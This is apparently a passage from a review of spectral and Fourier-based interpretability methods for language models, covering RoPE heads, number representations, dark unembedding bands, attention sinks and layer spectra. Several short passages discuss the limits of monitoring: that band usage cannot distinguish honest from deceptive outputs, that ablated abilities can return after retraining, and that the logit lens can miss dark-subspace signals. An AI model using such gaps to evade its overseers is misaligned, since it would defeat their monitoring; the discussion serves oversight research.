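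The null model changes what the high ranks mean. The previous-token heads in the RoPE models stand out because their D values stayed close to those of random matrices while the values of other heads fell, bringing each model's median across all heads to between 0.40 and 0.45.

The connection to particular frequencies is weaker. Statistical controls for how each head used its rotating pairs reduced the association between D and previous-token attention by 61 percent in Pythia-410m and 38 percent in Pythia-1.4B. When Li scrambled the pairs and their frequencies, the same controls still reduced the association by 31 to 38 percent on average. Much of the association therefore depends on which dimensions rotate at all, not on how fast they rotate.

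### An ablation that damages induction

Previous-token heads matter for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and A appears again, the model predicts B. A previous-token head records at B's position that A came before it, and a head in a later layer uses that record to find B.

RoPE's contribution to an attention score has a cosine part, which is the same for a token one step back and one step ahead, and a sine part, which has opposite signs in the two directions. Li removed the sine part from one head at a time in all three RoPE models. In each model, removing it from one of the two strongest previous-token heads damaged induction the most. Cross-entropy loss on the induction task rose from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410m, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama-3-8B. For at least 92 percent of the heads in each model, removing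 the sine part had almost no effect.

Li overstates the result by describing induction as eliminated. A loss of 2.24 corresponds to a probability of about 11 percent for the right token, and in Llama that probability was about 40 percent after ablation. But the ablation shows that the trained models use the sine part in these heads, and Li had predicted which kind of head would matter.

### When the signature appears

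Pythia's developers released copies of the models saved during training, so Li could follow the signature through 22 checkpoints of Pythia-410m and 22 of a smaller version. At first, every head matched the random null model. Between steps 512 and 1,000, the strength of previous-token attention in the relevant head rose from 0.37 to 0.95, and the head's rank on a measure of directional rotation rose from the bottom 4 percent to the top 10 percent.

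Li could not identify the future previous-token head from its weights before this jump. The checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the signature or the behaviour changed first. D declined later in the other heads and kept declining through most of training. The contrast between the heads in a finished model therefore results partly from training after the function had formed, much as coherence between brain areas can result from communication.

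### Retraining without the usual mechanism

An ablation can't show whether a model could have learned the same function in another way. Li therefore trained two-layer models from scratch on a task that requires induction, penalising them for using particular mechanisms. Li trained each version with five different random seeds.

All versions learned the task, but the restrictions slowed them down. Unrestricted RoPE models took about 940 steps to form the induction circuit. They took about 1.4 times as long with the sine part suppressed and 1.66 times as long with M forced to be symmetric. Models with learned position vectors took 600 steps when unrestricted and 1,740 when M had to be symmetric. Li had expected a smaller delay in that last case and a larger one from suppressing the sine part.

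The RoPE models still formed previous-token heads under each restriction. When M was symmetric, the rotation still let these heads distinguish earlier tokens from later ones. When the sine part was removed, cosines alone produced a score that peaked one token back. Such a score is the same for the previous and next tokens, but a language model can't attend to later tokens, so only the previous one can receive attention.

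### Needed by the model but not by the function

These results are compatible because ablation shows what a trained model depends on, while retraining shows what the function requires. In the trained model, the later head has learned to use the record that the previous-token head makes. Removing the mechanism behind that record leaves the later head without its input, and the model has no chance to adapt. If the mechanism is missing from the start, training can shape both heads around another one. The extra training time this takes shows that the original solution is easier to find.

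Li's retrained models are tiny, but Shi and colleagues found a similar contrast in language models with 380 million parameters, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. When they stopped the rotation of the two pairs in the main band of a trained model, its average score on retrieval tasks fell from 27.7 to 21.6 percent, and its score on one task with long documents fell from 17.6 to 2.2 percent. Its performance on commonsense reasoning hardly changed.

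They then trained new models without the band of slower rotations. At the training length, a model with the band scored 30.8 percent on retrieval, and one without it scored 30.2 percent. On texts twice as long, the model without the band found a hidden item 98 percent of the time in the easiest test, and the model with the band never found it. The model without the band was still erratic at other lengths. The finished model relied on the band for retrieval, but a model trained without it retrieved about as well at the training length and often better on longer texts.

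The same caution applies to the claim that a model's ability "requires" a band, head or feature. If the only evidence is an ablation, the claim applies only to the weights that were tested, and a retrained model might not need the same part.

### What an overseer could infer from band usage

Li's measures could be used to pick out heads that may attend by position from a RoPE model's weights alone. The band's period also roughly indicates the distances that shaped training, and so the text lengths at which the model might have trouble. Both uses need to be confirmed by running the model. In GPT-2, no spectral measure predicted which heads would matter when Li ablated the antisymmetric part of M.

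Band usage would be a poor way to monitor what a model is doing at a given moment. Wu and colleagues found nearly the same frequency profile in Qwen when it processed general instructions and mathematics problems, so the profile is unlikely to distinguish an honest answer from a deceptive one. Heavy use of low frequencies doesn't establish that a head is processing meaning, let alone which meaning.

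Disabling a band is also an unreliable way to remove an ability permanently. It may work on the current weights, just as stopping the main band damaged retrieval, but further training could restore the ability through another mechanism. An overseer would need to retest the behaviour after every round of training, because checking only the disabled band would miss the ability's return.

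## Fourier peaks in how language models represent numbers

Engineers choose RoPE's frequencies, but training can also produce periodic patterns that nobody designed. The best-studied ones are in how models represent numbers. If we list a model's embeddings for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and take the Fourier transform along the list, power often concentrates at a few periods. A peak at period 10 means that part of the embedding tends to repeat every ten numbers, as the last digit does. In small networks trained on modular addition, the periodic components behind such peaks are part of the mechanism that computes the sums. In language models, similar peaks appear even when a probe can't read the last digit from the embeddings.

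### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 7 is 3 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the possible pairs of numbers. The networks memorised those pairs quickly but got the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out from one network's weights how it computes a sum.

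The network places each number a on several circles, at the angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that differs between circles. It stores the cosine and sine of the angle, and adds angles with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

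On a 12-hour clock, 8 and 7 lie at 240 and 210 degrees. Their cosines are −0.5 and −0.866, and their sines are −0.866 and −0.5. By the angle-addition identities, the sum of the two angles has a cosine of 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. This is the point at 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The answer 3 therefore scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87.

With 113 numbers, one slow circle would barely separate neighbours, since the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998. The network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number scores −1.97, because the five waves peak together only at the right answer.

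Ablations supported this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output scores made its predictions clearly worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 percent. Nanda and colleagues also identified ten directions in the layer before the output, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) applied the same pair of tests, keeping only five selected components and then removing only those, to models that learned modular addition and subtraction in synthetic languages. It also found that the models relied on the selected components.

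The circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 training passes, before accuracy on new pairs jumped. An internal measure can therefore change before behaviour does. But Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to track only because they had already analysed the finished network, so they could not have used this measure to predict the jump during a first training run.

### The same circle, a different algorithm

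Even in this network, the spectrum alone would have been slightly misleading, because the embeddings had six peaks but the later parts of the network made significant use of only five.

Finding that a network represents numbers on a circle also doesn't show how it adds them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that some average the two numbers' points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint's direction from the centre usually indicates the sum, but not when the points are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. With this "pizza" algorithm, the right answer should therefore score lower when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, whereas with the "clock" algorithm, which adds the angles, the distance between them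 shouldn't matter. In a network without ordinary attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the output scores from each circle, and the clock formula about 75 percent.

That network also had circles that contributed little to its accuracy. Three of its circles achieved 99.7 percent accuracy by themselves, while three others achieved only 16.7 percent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the weaker three helped early in training and then fell out of use. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a more abstract description covers the different solutions. Even if that is right, predicting which sums a network will get wrong still requires knowing which solution it uses.

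### Ordinary addition in language models

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so it is less obvious why a language model would use circles for it. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add numbers up to 260 and found peaks near periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in its layers' contributions to the answer. They proposed that low-frequency waves give the approximate size of the sum and high-frequency waves determine the exact digit.

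Researchers tested this hypothesis by filtering waves out of the model's attention layers and its MLP layers, which process each position separately. Without filtering, the model was 99.7 percent accurate. Removing slow waves from the MLP layers cut accuracy to 35.9 percent, and the wrong answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Removing fast waves from the attention layers cut accuracy to 78.4 percent, with errors smaller than 6. The kinds of error are better evidence for the hypothesis than the drops in accuracy, because almost any damage lowers accuracy, but the hypothesis predicts which mistakes each filter should cause.

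Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models that they had not fine-tuned. They described each number as a helix, combining a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They then gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced its internal state for that number with the helix's approximation of the state for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the true internal state and 3.1 for a polynomial curve with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the curve's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. But they could not isolate the step in which the model combines two helices into a third, so the evidence for the representation is stronger than the evidence for the clock algorithm.

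A model can also add fairly well without the peaks. GPT-2 XL trained on addition from random weights showed none and still reached 94.4 percent accuracy. As with the position-encoding mechanisms in the previous section, a trained model may rely on the waves even though the task doesn't require them.

### Peaks in systems that can't separate the digits

All four researchers from the GPT-2 XL study later examined how much one can conclude from a peak alone. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the embeddings of 0 to 999 and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models with other designs, and in older word embeddings. They found the same peaks without a model, in counts of how often each number appears in the training text.

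The counts are probably periodic because people write round numbers more often than others. A model that predicts text has to learn how common each number is, so it can pick up this pattern without learning anything else about numbers. The three peaks need not reflect three separate features. Any pattern that repeats every ten numbers can have harmonics at periods 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2, just as a sawtooth brain wave has harmonics. A peak at period 2 may therefore come from a preference for multiples of ten rather than a feature for even numbers.

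To compare designs fairly, Fu and colleagues trained several models on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They then trained linear probes to read a number's remainder from its embedding. For division by 10, the remainder is the last digit. They reported the results as Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Here T is the number of possible remainders, and κ is a percentage, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The transformer scored 85 for the last digit (about 87 percent correct) and 96 for telling even from odd. Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network, scored 78 and 95. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, and the raw counts scored no better than chance on either task. Yet the LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer did.

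Fu and colleagues cite work by Nanda's and Zhou's groups as examples of inferring modular structure from spectra. This is a little unfair, because both groups also ran ablations, but the criticism does apply to anyone who relies on the spectrum alone.

### Why a peak is not enough

Fu and colleagues prove a theorem that explains the difference. If N numbers are sorted into T groups by their remainder when divided by T, and Φ is the total power at period T and its harmonics, then Φ/N equals the average squared distance between the groups' average embeddings and the overall average. A peak at period 10 therefore shows that the embeddings of numbers ending in 3 differ on average from those of numbers ending in 4, but not how widely the embeddings within each group are scattered.

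The theorem has two parts. If Φ is zero, the groups have identical averages, and Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can beat chance, so power at the period is necessary. That conclusion is slightly too strong. Suppose the embeddings of 0 to 5 are −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2. The even and odd numbers both average zero, so there is no power at period 2, but calling everything below zero "even" and everything above it "odd" gets four of the six right. The conclusion holds for logistic regression, the linear probe they used, because its best fit ignores the embedding when the averages are equal.

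To show that power is not sufficient, they construct embeddings with a single coordinate. Write each number as n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete groups of T below it. Then set

e(n) = Ar + Bm

For the numbers 0 to 11 with T = 3, A = 1 and B = 0.1, the embeddings lie between 0 and 0.3 for remainder 0, between 1 and 1.3 for remainder 1, and between 2 and 2.3 for remainder 2, so two cuts separate them perfectly. If B is 10, the embeddings are 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12, 20, 21, 22, 30, 31 and 32, and the remainders repeat 0, 1, 2 along the line. A linear classifier can divide the line into only three stretches, one for each remainder, so it classifies at most 6 of the 12 numbers correctly. With 3,000 numbers, the limit falls to 33.4 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. But Φ is 8 for both values of B, because B shifts all three averages equally.

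This proves the theorem as stated, but it is a poor model of a visible peak. With B at 10, the power is 8 at period 3 but 133 and 71 at the neighbouring periods of 4 and 2.4, so a plot would show a dip. A better example uses random scatter. Every even number out of 1,000 gets the value 0.1 and every odd number gets −0.1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The power at period 2 will be about 11 times the typical power at other periods, yet the best cut correctly identifies only 54 percent of the numbers as even or odd. This is because the transform combines a tiny difference across all 1,000 numbers, while the probe has to classify each number separately. The theta/beta ratio has the same weakness when used as a test for ADHD.

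In the LSTM, the scatter within each group hid the differences between groups. Along the direction that best separated last digits, the ratio of between-group to within-group variance was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input as in a transformer, raised the LSTM's κ to 85 for even versus odd and 39 for the last digit.

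### What the training data contribute

Fu and colleagues also changed what a transformer could learn about numbers during training. Sometimes they limited which tokens the model could process together. Other times they replaced the numbers in a text with a sequence of numbers from other documents, or replaced each number with a random one, choosing common numbers more often.

| Change during training | κ for the last digit |
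|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72 |
| One number visible at a time | 45 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 41 |
| Numbers taken from other documents | 29 |
| Every number redrawn at random | chance |

The peaks were nearly identical in every case. Redrawing the numbers destroys any relation between a number and its surroundings but preserves how often each number occurs, so these counts are enough to produce the peaks. The probe's success depends on the relations that redrawing destroys. The model trained on redrawn numbers is a much better null model than a network with random weights, because it has learned from realistic text and differs from the model trained on the original text only in what it could learn about numbers.

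Training on arithmetic can produce separable remainders in another way. The tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits, so a model adding nine-digit numbers has to produce each group modulo 1,000. For example, 700 + 600 gives 300 with a carry. In models trained on such sums, probes scored almost perfectly on remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When every sum fitted into a single token, nothing wrapped around and the scores stayed near chance. In base 15, probes could read the remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead, so the periods come from the numeral system rather than from transformers themselves.

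### From decoding to use

A κ of 85 shows that someone can read the last digit from the embedding, but it doesn't show that the model uses that digit. Fu and colleagues found that their original model learned long addition faster than the one trained on redrawn numbers. But redrawing removed everything the model could learn from the text about how numbers relate to one another, so we can't attribute the difference to the last digit.

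A direct test would be to edit the model's representation of a digit. Suppose a model is adding 23 and 45, and an experimenter changes only the part of its internal state that encodes the last digit of 23, so that it encodes 7 instead of 3. If the model uses this part to add, it should output 72 instead of 68. An equally large change in a random direction should not have this effect. After the digit is edited, the model should still represent the first number as being in the twenties.

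Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using waves of period 2, 5 and 10 among others, rather than moving around the circle on which it represents months. It later converts 14 to February. When the researchers transferred the relevant part of its internal state into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. At the position where it answers, the circle of months appeared only several layers after the model had computed the sum.

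They also used probes trained on ordinary addition to change the sum inside the month questions, and the answers shifted to the predicted months. But they had to make the waves ten times their normal size, which may have pushed the model into states it never enters by itself. An ablation avoids that problem. Switching off 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in one layer's MLP, cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the others left it at 86 percent.

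The result does not carry over to every model. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) looked for directions along which swapping the internal states of two addition problems also swaps the answers. The 11 directions closest to the Fourier waves produced about 84 percent of the full effect in Llama-3.1-8B and about 23 percent in Gemma 4 12B. Part of this gap may come from the method, because 11 is a larger share of Llama's full set of 16 directions than of Gemma's 22. But when they changed the waves directly, the intended number became the top answer in 52 percent of cases in Llama and about 5 percent in Gemma, which is close to chance. Gemma's late layers also arrange sums in a circle by last digit, so looking at the circle would not have revealed the difference.

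### Why modular addition was a favourable case

Nanda and colleagues could check the network's answer to all 12,769 possible pairs. They also had an explicit algorithm, which predicted the score of every answer to every pair. Its formula had only five adjustable numbers and explained 95 percent of the variance in about 1.4 million scores. The algorithm also implied which ablations should hurt the network and which should not. Because the clock account made such precise predictions, Zhong's group could test it on other networks and show that some use a different algorithm.

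Researchers who study ordinary addition in language models know the task and have some of the predictions, but they don't yet have the complete algorithm. For a property such as deception, nobody can list all the inputs or write a formula for the right internal state, so a claim based on a spectral pattern in a model's activations would start with much less support. Choosing what to monitor by peak size could also lead to the wrong choice, such as reading the last digit from the LSTM instead of the transformer.

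## Singular-value bands and spectra taken across layers

The unembedding matrix turns a model's final residual vector into a score for every possible next token. Its singular vectors are directions in the residual stream, and each singular value measures how strongly a signal along that direction changes the scores. Researchers often interpret a model's intermediate states by multiplying them by this matrix, a technique called the logit lens. Directions with small singular values barely affect the scores, so an overseer who relies on the logit lens could miss information stored along them.

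### Twenty bands of the unembedding matrix

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, looked for such signals in Llama 2, a family of models Meta released in 2023. The 13-billion-parameter version has 5,120 dimensions in its residual stream, and so 5,120 singular vectors. Cancedda sorted these by singular value and divided them into 20 bands of 256. The band with the smallest singular values, the last 5 percent, is the "dark" subspace, named by analogy with dark matter. Cancedda suspected that models might store long-range information there because it would hardly affect the next prediction.

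A spectral filter keeps some bands and removes the rest. If the columns of V are the singular vectors to keep, the filter replaces a vector h with its projection VVᵀh. The basic filters keep bands 1 to k, so they remove the dark band unless k is 20. A second set removes only what is dark for both the unembedding matrix and the embedding matrix, which supplies the input vectors. As a control, Cancedda removed the same number of random, mutually orthogonal directions.

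Cancedda applied the filters to one MLP layer at a time and measured the loss on 405 English texts. Filtering layers 0 and 3 raised the loss far more than filtering any other layer. At layer 3, the loss stayed high until the filter let the dark band through, even when it kept the other 95 percent of directions. Removing the directions that were dark for both matrices also raised the loss more than removing random directions.

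### From dark signals to the attention sink

These results showed that the model uses the dark band, but not what for. The first clue was that the MLP at layer 3 adds a very long vector, almost entirely in the dark band, at the first token. This vector remains there until the last few layers. The first token is usually an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning.

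Sinks are useful because softmax makes a head's attention add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant. Suppose the first token has a score of 5 and nine others have 0. The first token gets 94 percent of the attention, and because its value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If the first token's score fell to 0, the other nine would get 90 percent between them, and the head would copy irrelevant information.

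Cancedda then tested whether the damage came from the first token. Llama 2 begins every text with the same special token, which cannot attend to later ones, so its internal state is always the same. Cancedda swapped the filtered components between texts, at the same position and layer, instead of deleting them. This gave every other token the wrong dark signal but left the first token unchanged. The sharp change in loss at the dark band disappeared, and it returned when Cancedda filtered only the first token.

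These two tests justify narrowing the label from "dark signals matter" to "this band serves the attention sink". They would miss a dark signal that depended only on a token's position, because it would be much the same in both texts and would survive the swap. The large effect comes from the first token, but the band may have other uses.

A last set of filters kept the dark band and removed the bands just before it. Removing 25 percent of the singular vectors this way after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74, so the model typically gave the correct token about a quarter less probability. With 10 percent of directions removed after layer 3, the model wrote coherent sentences about grizzly bears when the filter spared the dark band, but repeated fragments of letters and numbers when the filter removed the doubly dark components.

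### Where the sink vector comes from

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the long vector to the same MLP layers as Cancedda in both the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. In a few coordinates, these layers produce massive activations, values thousands of times larger than usual. The output in coordinate k is roughly

λₖ(s · h)²

where h is the layer's normalised input, s is a trigger direction that the affected coordinates share, and λₖ is a large constant. Doubling the input's component along s therefore quadruples the output. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers transform it in the same way in every text and turn it towards s. In the seven models they checked, over 98 percent of the vocabulary triggered massive activations when placed first.

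Before the next attention layer, normalisation rescales the first token's vector to a standard length. This shrinks all but the few huge coordinates almost to zero, so the result is nearly the same whatever the first token was. Sun and colleagues found that the resulting keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that the first token's direction becomes almost constant after one layer and that attention sinks appear in the layers after it. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single coordinate of the MLP's input controls whether the massive activations appear.

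### A band or a few directions?

This later work suggests that the sink depends on far fewer than 256 directions. Cancedda's 5 percent limit came from dividing the spectrum into 20 equal parts for convenience. The singular values fall at the very end of the spectrum, which is a reason to examine the end separately, but not to set the boundary at 256 directions. If the sink depended on a single direction, removing the whole band would do the same damage, and the other 255 directions would be labeled the same way only because they were in its band.

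The random control can't rule this out. A random 5 percent of directions captures on average 5 percent of any given vector's squared length, so removing them leaves the sink vector almost intact. A stricter test would remove only the sink vector in one run, and everything in the dark band except the sink vector in another.

Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, ran a test closer to this on Llama-3-8B. Fixing the three coordinates with massive activations cut the share of attention on the first token from 0.675 to 0.049, while fixing three random coordinates had no visible effect. But the same intervention left the sink in place in GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, so this mechanism doesn't apply to every model. Li used only eight sequences.

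Li's results also show that loss is a poor measure of damage to the sink. Loss rose from 3.8 to 8.3 in GPT-2 and from 3.4 to 9.2 in Pythia, even though the sinks survived. In Llama it rose from 3.2 to 14.1, worse than the 11.8 expected from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Massive activations evidently affect more than the sink. Cancedda's experiments judged damage by loss, so the filters may also have affected more than the sink.

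The dark band probably contains other signals too. Cancedda found that some later tokens also attract a lot of attention and, from about layer 13, have large dark components. But their vectors were nearly at right angles to the first token's, so they seem to use different dark directions. Cancedda could not tell whether these tokens were additional sinks and suggested using finer bands to find out.

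It is also unclear whether the sink vector needs to be dark. Cancedda reasoned that what heads copy from a sink should interfere as little as possible with the next prediction. But heads copy the sink's value vector, so a small value vector would be enough. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the sink vector was dark only for the unembedding matrix. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with two residual streams, only one of which fed the unembedding matrix. The models rebuilt the massive activations in that stream, although the activations could still lie in directions that have little effect on the matrix's output.

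### Models that need neither the spike nor the sink

Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. The sink ratio measures how common sinks are across the model's heads.

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
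| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each channel of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Attention sinks can form without massive activations, and a model can have massive activations but few sinks. In a gated model, the gate uses the current token's state to scale down what a head adds, so heads do not need a sink to stay inactive. An overseer therefore cannot assume that the dark band has the same role in gated models as in ungated ones.

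Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, studied a gated model with a cut-off that comes from theory. They measured how the attention output varies together across tokens and computed the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. With T tokens and D features of independent noise, nearly all the eigenvalues lie below

(1 + √(T/D))²

For 512 tokens and 2,048 features, this limit is 2.25. Kim and colleagues treat larger eigenvalues as structure. The limit is less arbitrary than 5 percent, but tokens in real text are related, so some eigenvalues would exceed it even without a sink. Better evidence comes from the leading direction, which matched the pattern of attention to sinks much more closely than chance before the gate and less closely after it.

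### How one token can look like compression

A large sink vector can also mislead researchers who compare spectra across layers. Many have found that the representations in a model's middle layers seem to collapse into a few dimensions, and have taken this as a sign that the model is forming abstractions. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one very long vector is enough to produce the effect. If M is the squared length of the first token's vector and R is the total for the other tokens, then the largest singular value σ₁ of the matrix of token vectors satisfies

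σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the other tokens line up with the first.

Suppose the first token has a vector of length 100 and 99 other tokens have vectors of length 1. The top component then accounts for at least 10,000/10,099, or 99 percent, of the sum of squared singular values, however varied the other tokens are. When researchers removed what the first MLP layer adds at the first token in LLaMA3 8B, the attention sinks disappeared. The entropy of the spectrum, which is low when a few components dominate, stayed near 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

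They still propose that compression helps the middle layers represent general features, partly because linear probes work best there. But if the drop in entropy comes mostly from the first token, it reveals little about the tokens that carry the text's content.

### Functions taken from earlier studies

In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) examined the transformation between layers instead of the representations. For each layer, they fitted the matrix that best predicts the layer's output from its input over 2,000 sequences. One of their measures, effective rank, counts the matrix's singular values above a small fraction of the largest. In GPT-2, it fell from 728 at layer 2 to 323 at layer 3, then rose to 756 at layer 11. The table of these figures also gives each layer a role, such as "Syntax Analysis" for layers 3 and 4 and "Semantic Core" for layers 5 and 6.

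The table's caption attributes these roles to earlier literature, so the spectra aren't evidence for them. It cites two works on BERT, an encoder, which reads a whole text at once, but CAST reports that RoBERTa, a similar encoder, lacks GPT-2's drop in rank and processes information differently from GPT-2. The boundaries between roles don't match the measurements either. Effective rank rises only from 357 to 384 where the label changes from "syntax" to "semantics", but from 468 to 628 within the three layers labelled "Context Integration". The roles are therefore no basis for deciding which layers to monitor.

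Fu, Liao and colleagues also interpret the drop in rank as compression for abstraction. Brain-imaging researchers call this reverse inference, or inferring a function from a pattern that has accompanied it before. The inference is weaker the more often the pattern occurs without the function. Suppose that 2 of 12 layers analyse syntax, and that low rank occurs in 80 percent of such layers and 50 percent of others. Finding low rank then raises the chance that a layer analyses syntax from 17 percent to only 24 percent.

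CAST tested whether its measurements were stable by resampling the data 20 times, varying the number of sequences, comparing four ways of fitting the matrix and changing the threshold for effective rank. Layer 3's effective rank varied from 64 to 507 depending on the threshold, while the first two layers stayed near 763. A non-linear version of the analysis found high rank throughout. CAST reports no tests on an untrained network and no ablation, and acknowledges that the spectra don't directly show what the patterns mean.

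Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, used an untrained network as a baseline. For each layer, they calculated a matrix describing how small changes to the input alter the output, then multiplied these matrices across all layers. In the untrained OLMo 3 7B model, the entropy-based effective rank was about 4,006 for the last layer alone and about 326 for the product across all layers. After training, the product's rank was about 42. Stacking layers therefore reduces the effective rank about twelvefold before training, and training reduces it about eightfold more. Groups of coordinates with correlated activity also explained more of the layers' behaviour than random groups did, even before training. Without the untrained baseline, readers might have attributed this grouping to learning. The calculation processed each token on its own, so it leaves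 out attention to other tokens.

### Wavelets on a series of 25 points

In *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026) treated a word's path through the layers as a signal in time. They compared pairs of sentences such as "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes". They projected the word's residual vector at every layer onto one direction, chosen to capture the average difference between metaphorical and literal uses. For GPT-2 Medium, each sentence gave a series of 25 numbers, one for the initial embedding and one for each of the 24 layers.

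They then compared each series with a wavelet, a short burst of waves, stretched to 25 scales. Their measure, conditional scale entropy, is high at a layer when the signal's energy is spread over many scales. Metaphors raised it in all five models. In GPT-2 Medium, the average increase was about 0.017 at positions 5 to 13, where entropy values were between 2.2 and 3.1.

The series are very short for this method. At scale a, the wavelet has a period of about 1.26a layers, and by the usual rule its results are unreliable within about 1.4a layers of either end. The middle of a 25-point series is 12 steps from each end, so scales above 8 have edge effects everywhere. At position 5, only scales 1 to 3 avoid them. The largest scale has a period of 31 layers, which is longer than the network. The smallest has a period of 1.26 layers, but a series with one value per layer can't capture a period below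 two. The results at that scale come from the straight lines the researchers drew between the points.

Each series was extended at both ends by repeating its first or last value. Both sentences in a pair got the same treatment, so edge effects alone would not create a difference between them. But a difference in later layers can show up at earlier positions. In GPT-2 Large and GPT-oss 20B, the significant range starts at position 0, before any layer has processed the context. The word is the same in both sentences, so the metaphor can't have changed its representation yet. The evidence that the paths differ somewhere is therefore stronger than the evidence for an "active zone" at a particular depth.

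Chakrabarti and colleagues ran more controls than the CAST group. They used permutation tests corrected for multiple comparisons, and repeated the analysis on 200 pairs from a standard collection of metaphors. In those pairs, the effect appeared at positions 0 to 4 with the original direction and at positions 5 to 10 with a direction fitted to the new pairs. They consider the second result a confirmation, but the shift also shows how much the effect's location depends on the choice of direction.

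Ten pairs of literal sentences that differed in complexity showed no effect, but this control used the direction fitted to metaphors. Fitting a new direction to the complexity pairs would have been a stronger test of whether a direction fitted to any contrast would raise the entropy. In another control, metaphors such as "She is a speeding bullet" differed from literal sentences such as "She is very fast", but the literal sentence also replaces a noun phrase with an adjective.

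They report no comparison with an untrained network and leave causal tests to future work. A comparison with artificial paths as smooth as the real ones would also be useful. Even if the difference survived both comparisons, it would show only that metaphors change the path's shape. Testing whether the model uses that shape to understand metaphors would require suppressing particular scales.

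## Features found in untrained networks, and subspaces that only appear to be used

PCA and singular value decomposition return directions at right angles to one another, so they can't find more directions than a model's activations have dimensions. Many interpretability researchers believe that models represent far more concepts than that, each with its own direction and only a few active at any one token. This is called the superposition hypothesis. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most popular tool for finding these directions.

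### How a sparse autoencoder finds and labels features

An SAE takes an activation vector x, computes a long list of numbers zⱼ that are mostly zero and never negative, and rebuilds the vector from them:

x̂ = Σ zⱼdⱼ + b

Here each dⱼ is a learned direction and b is a constant vector. A feature is one of these directions together with the learned rule for when it is active. The usual training objective, averaged over many activations, is to minimise

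|x − x̂|² + λ Σ zⱼ

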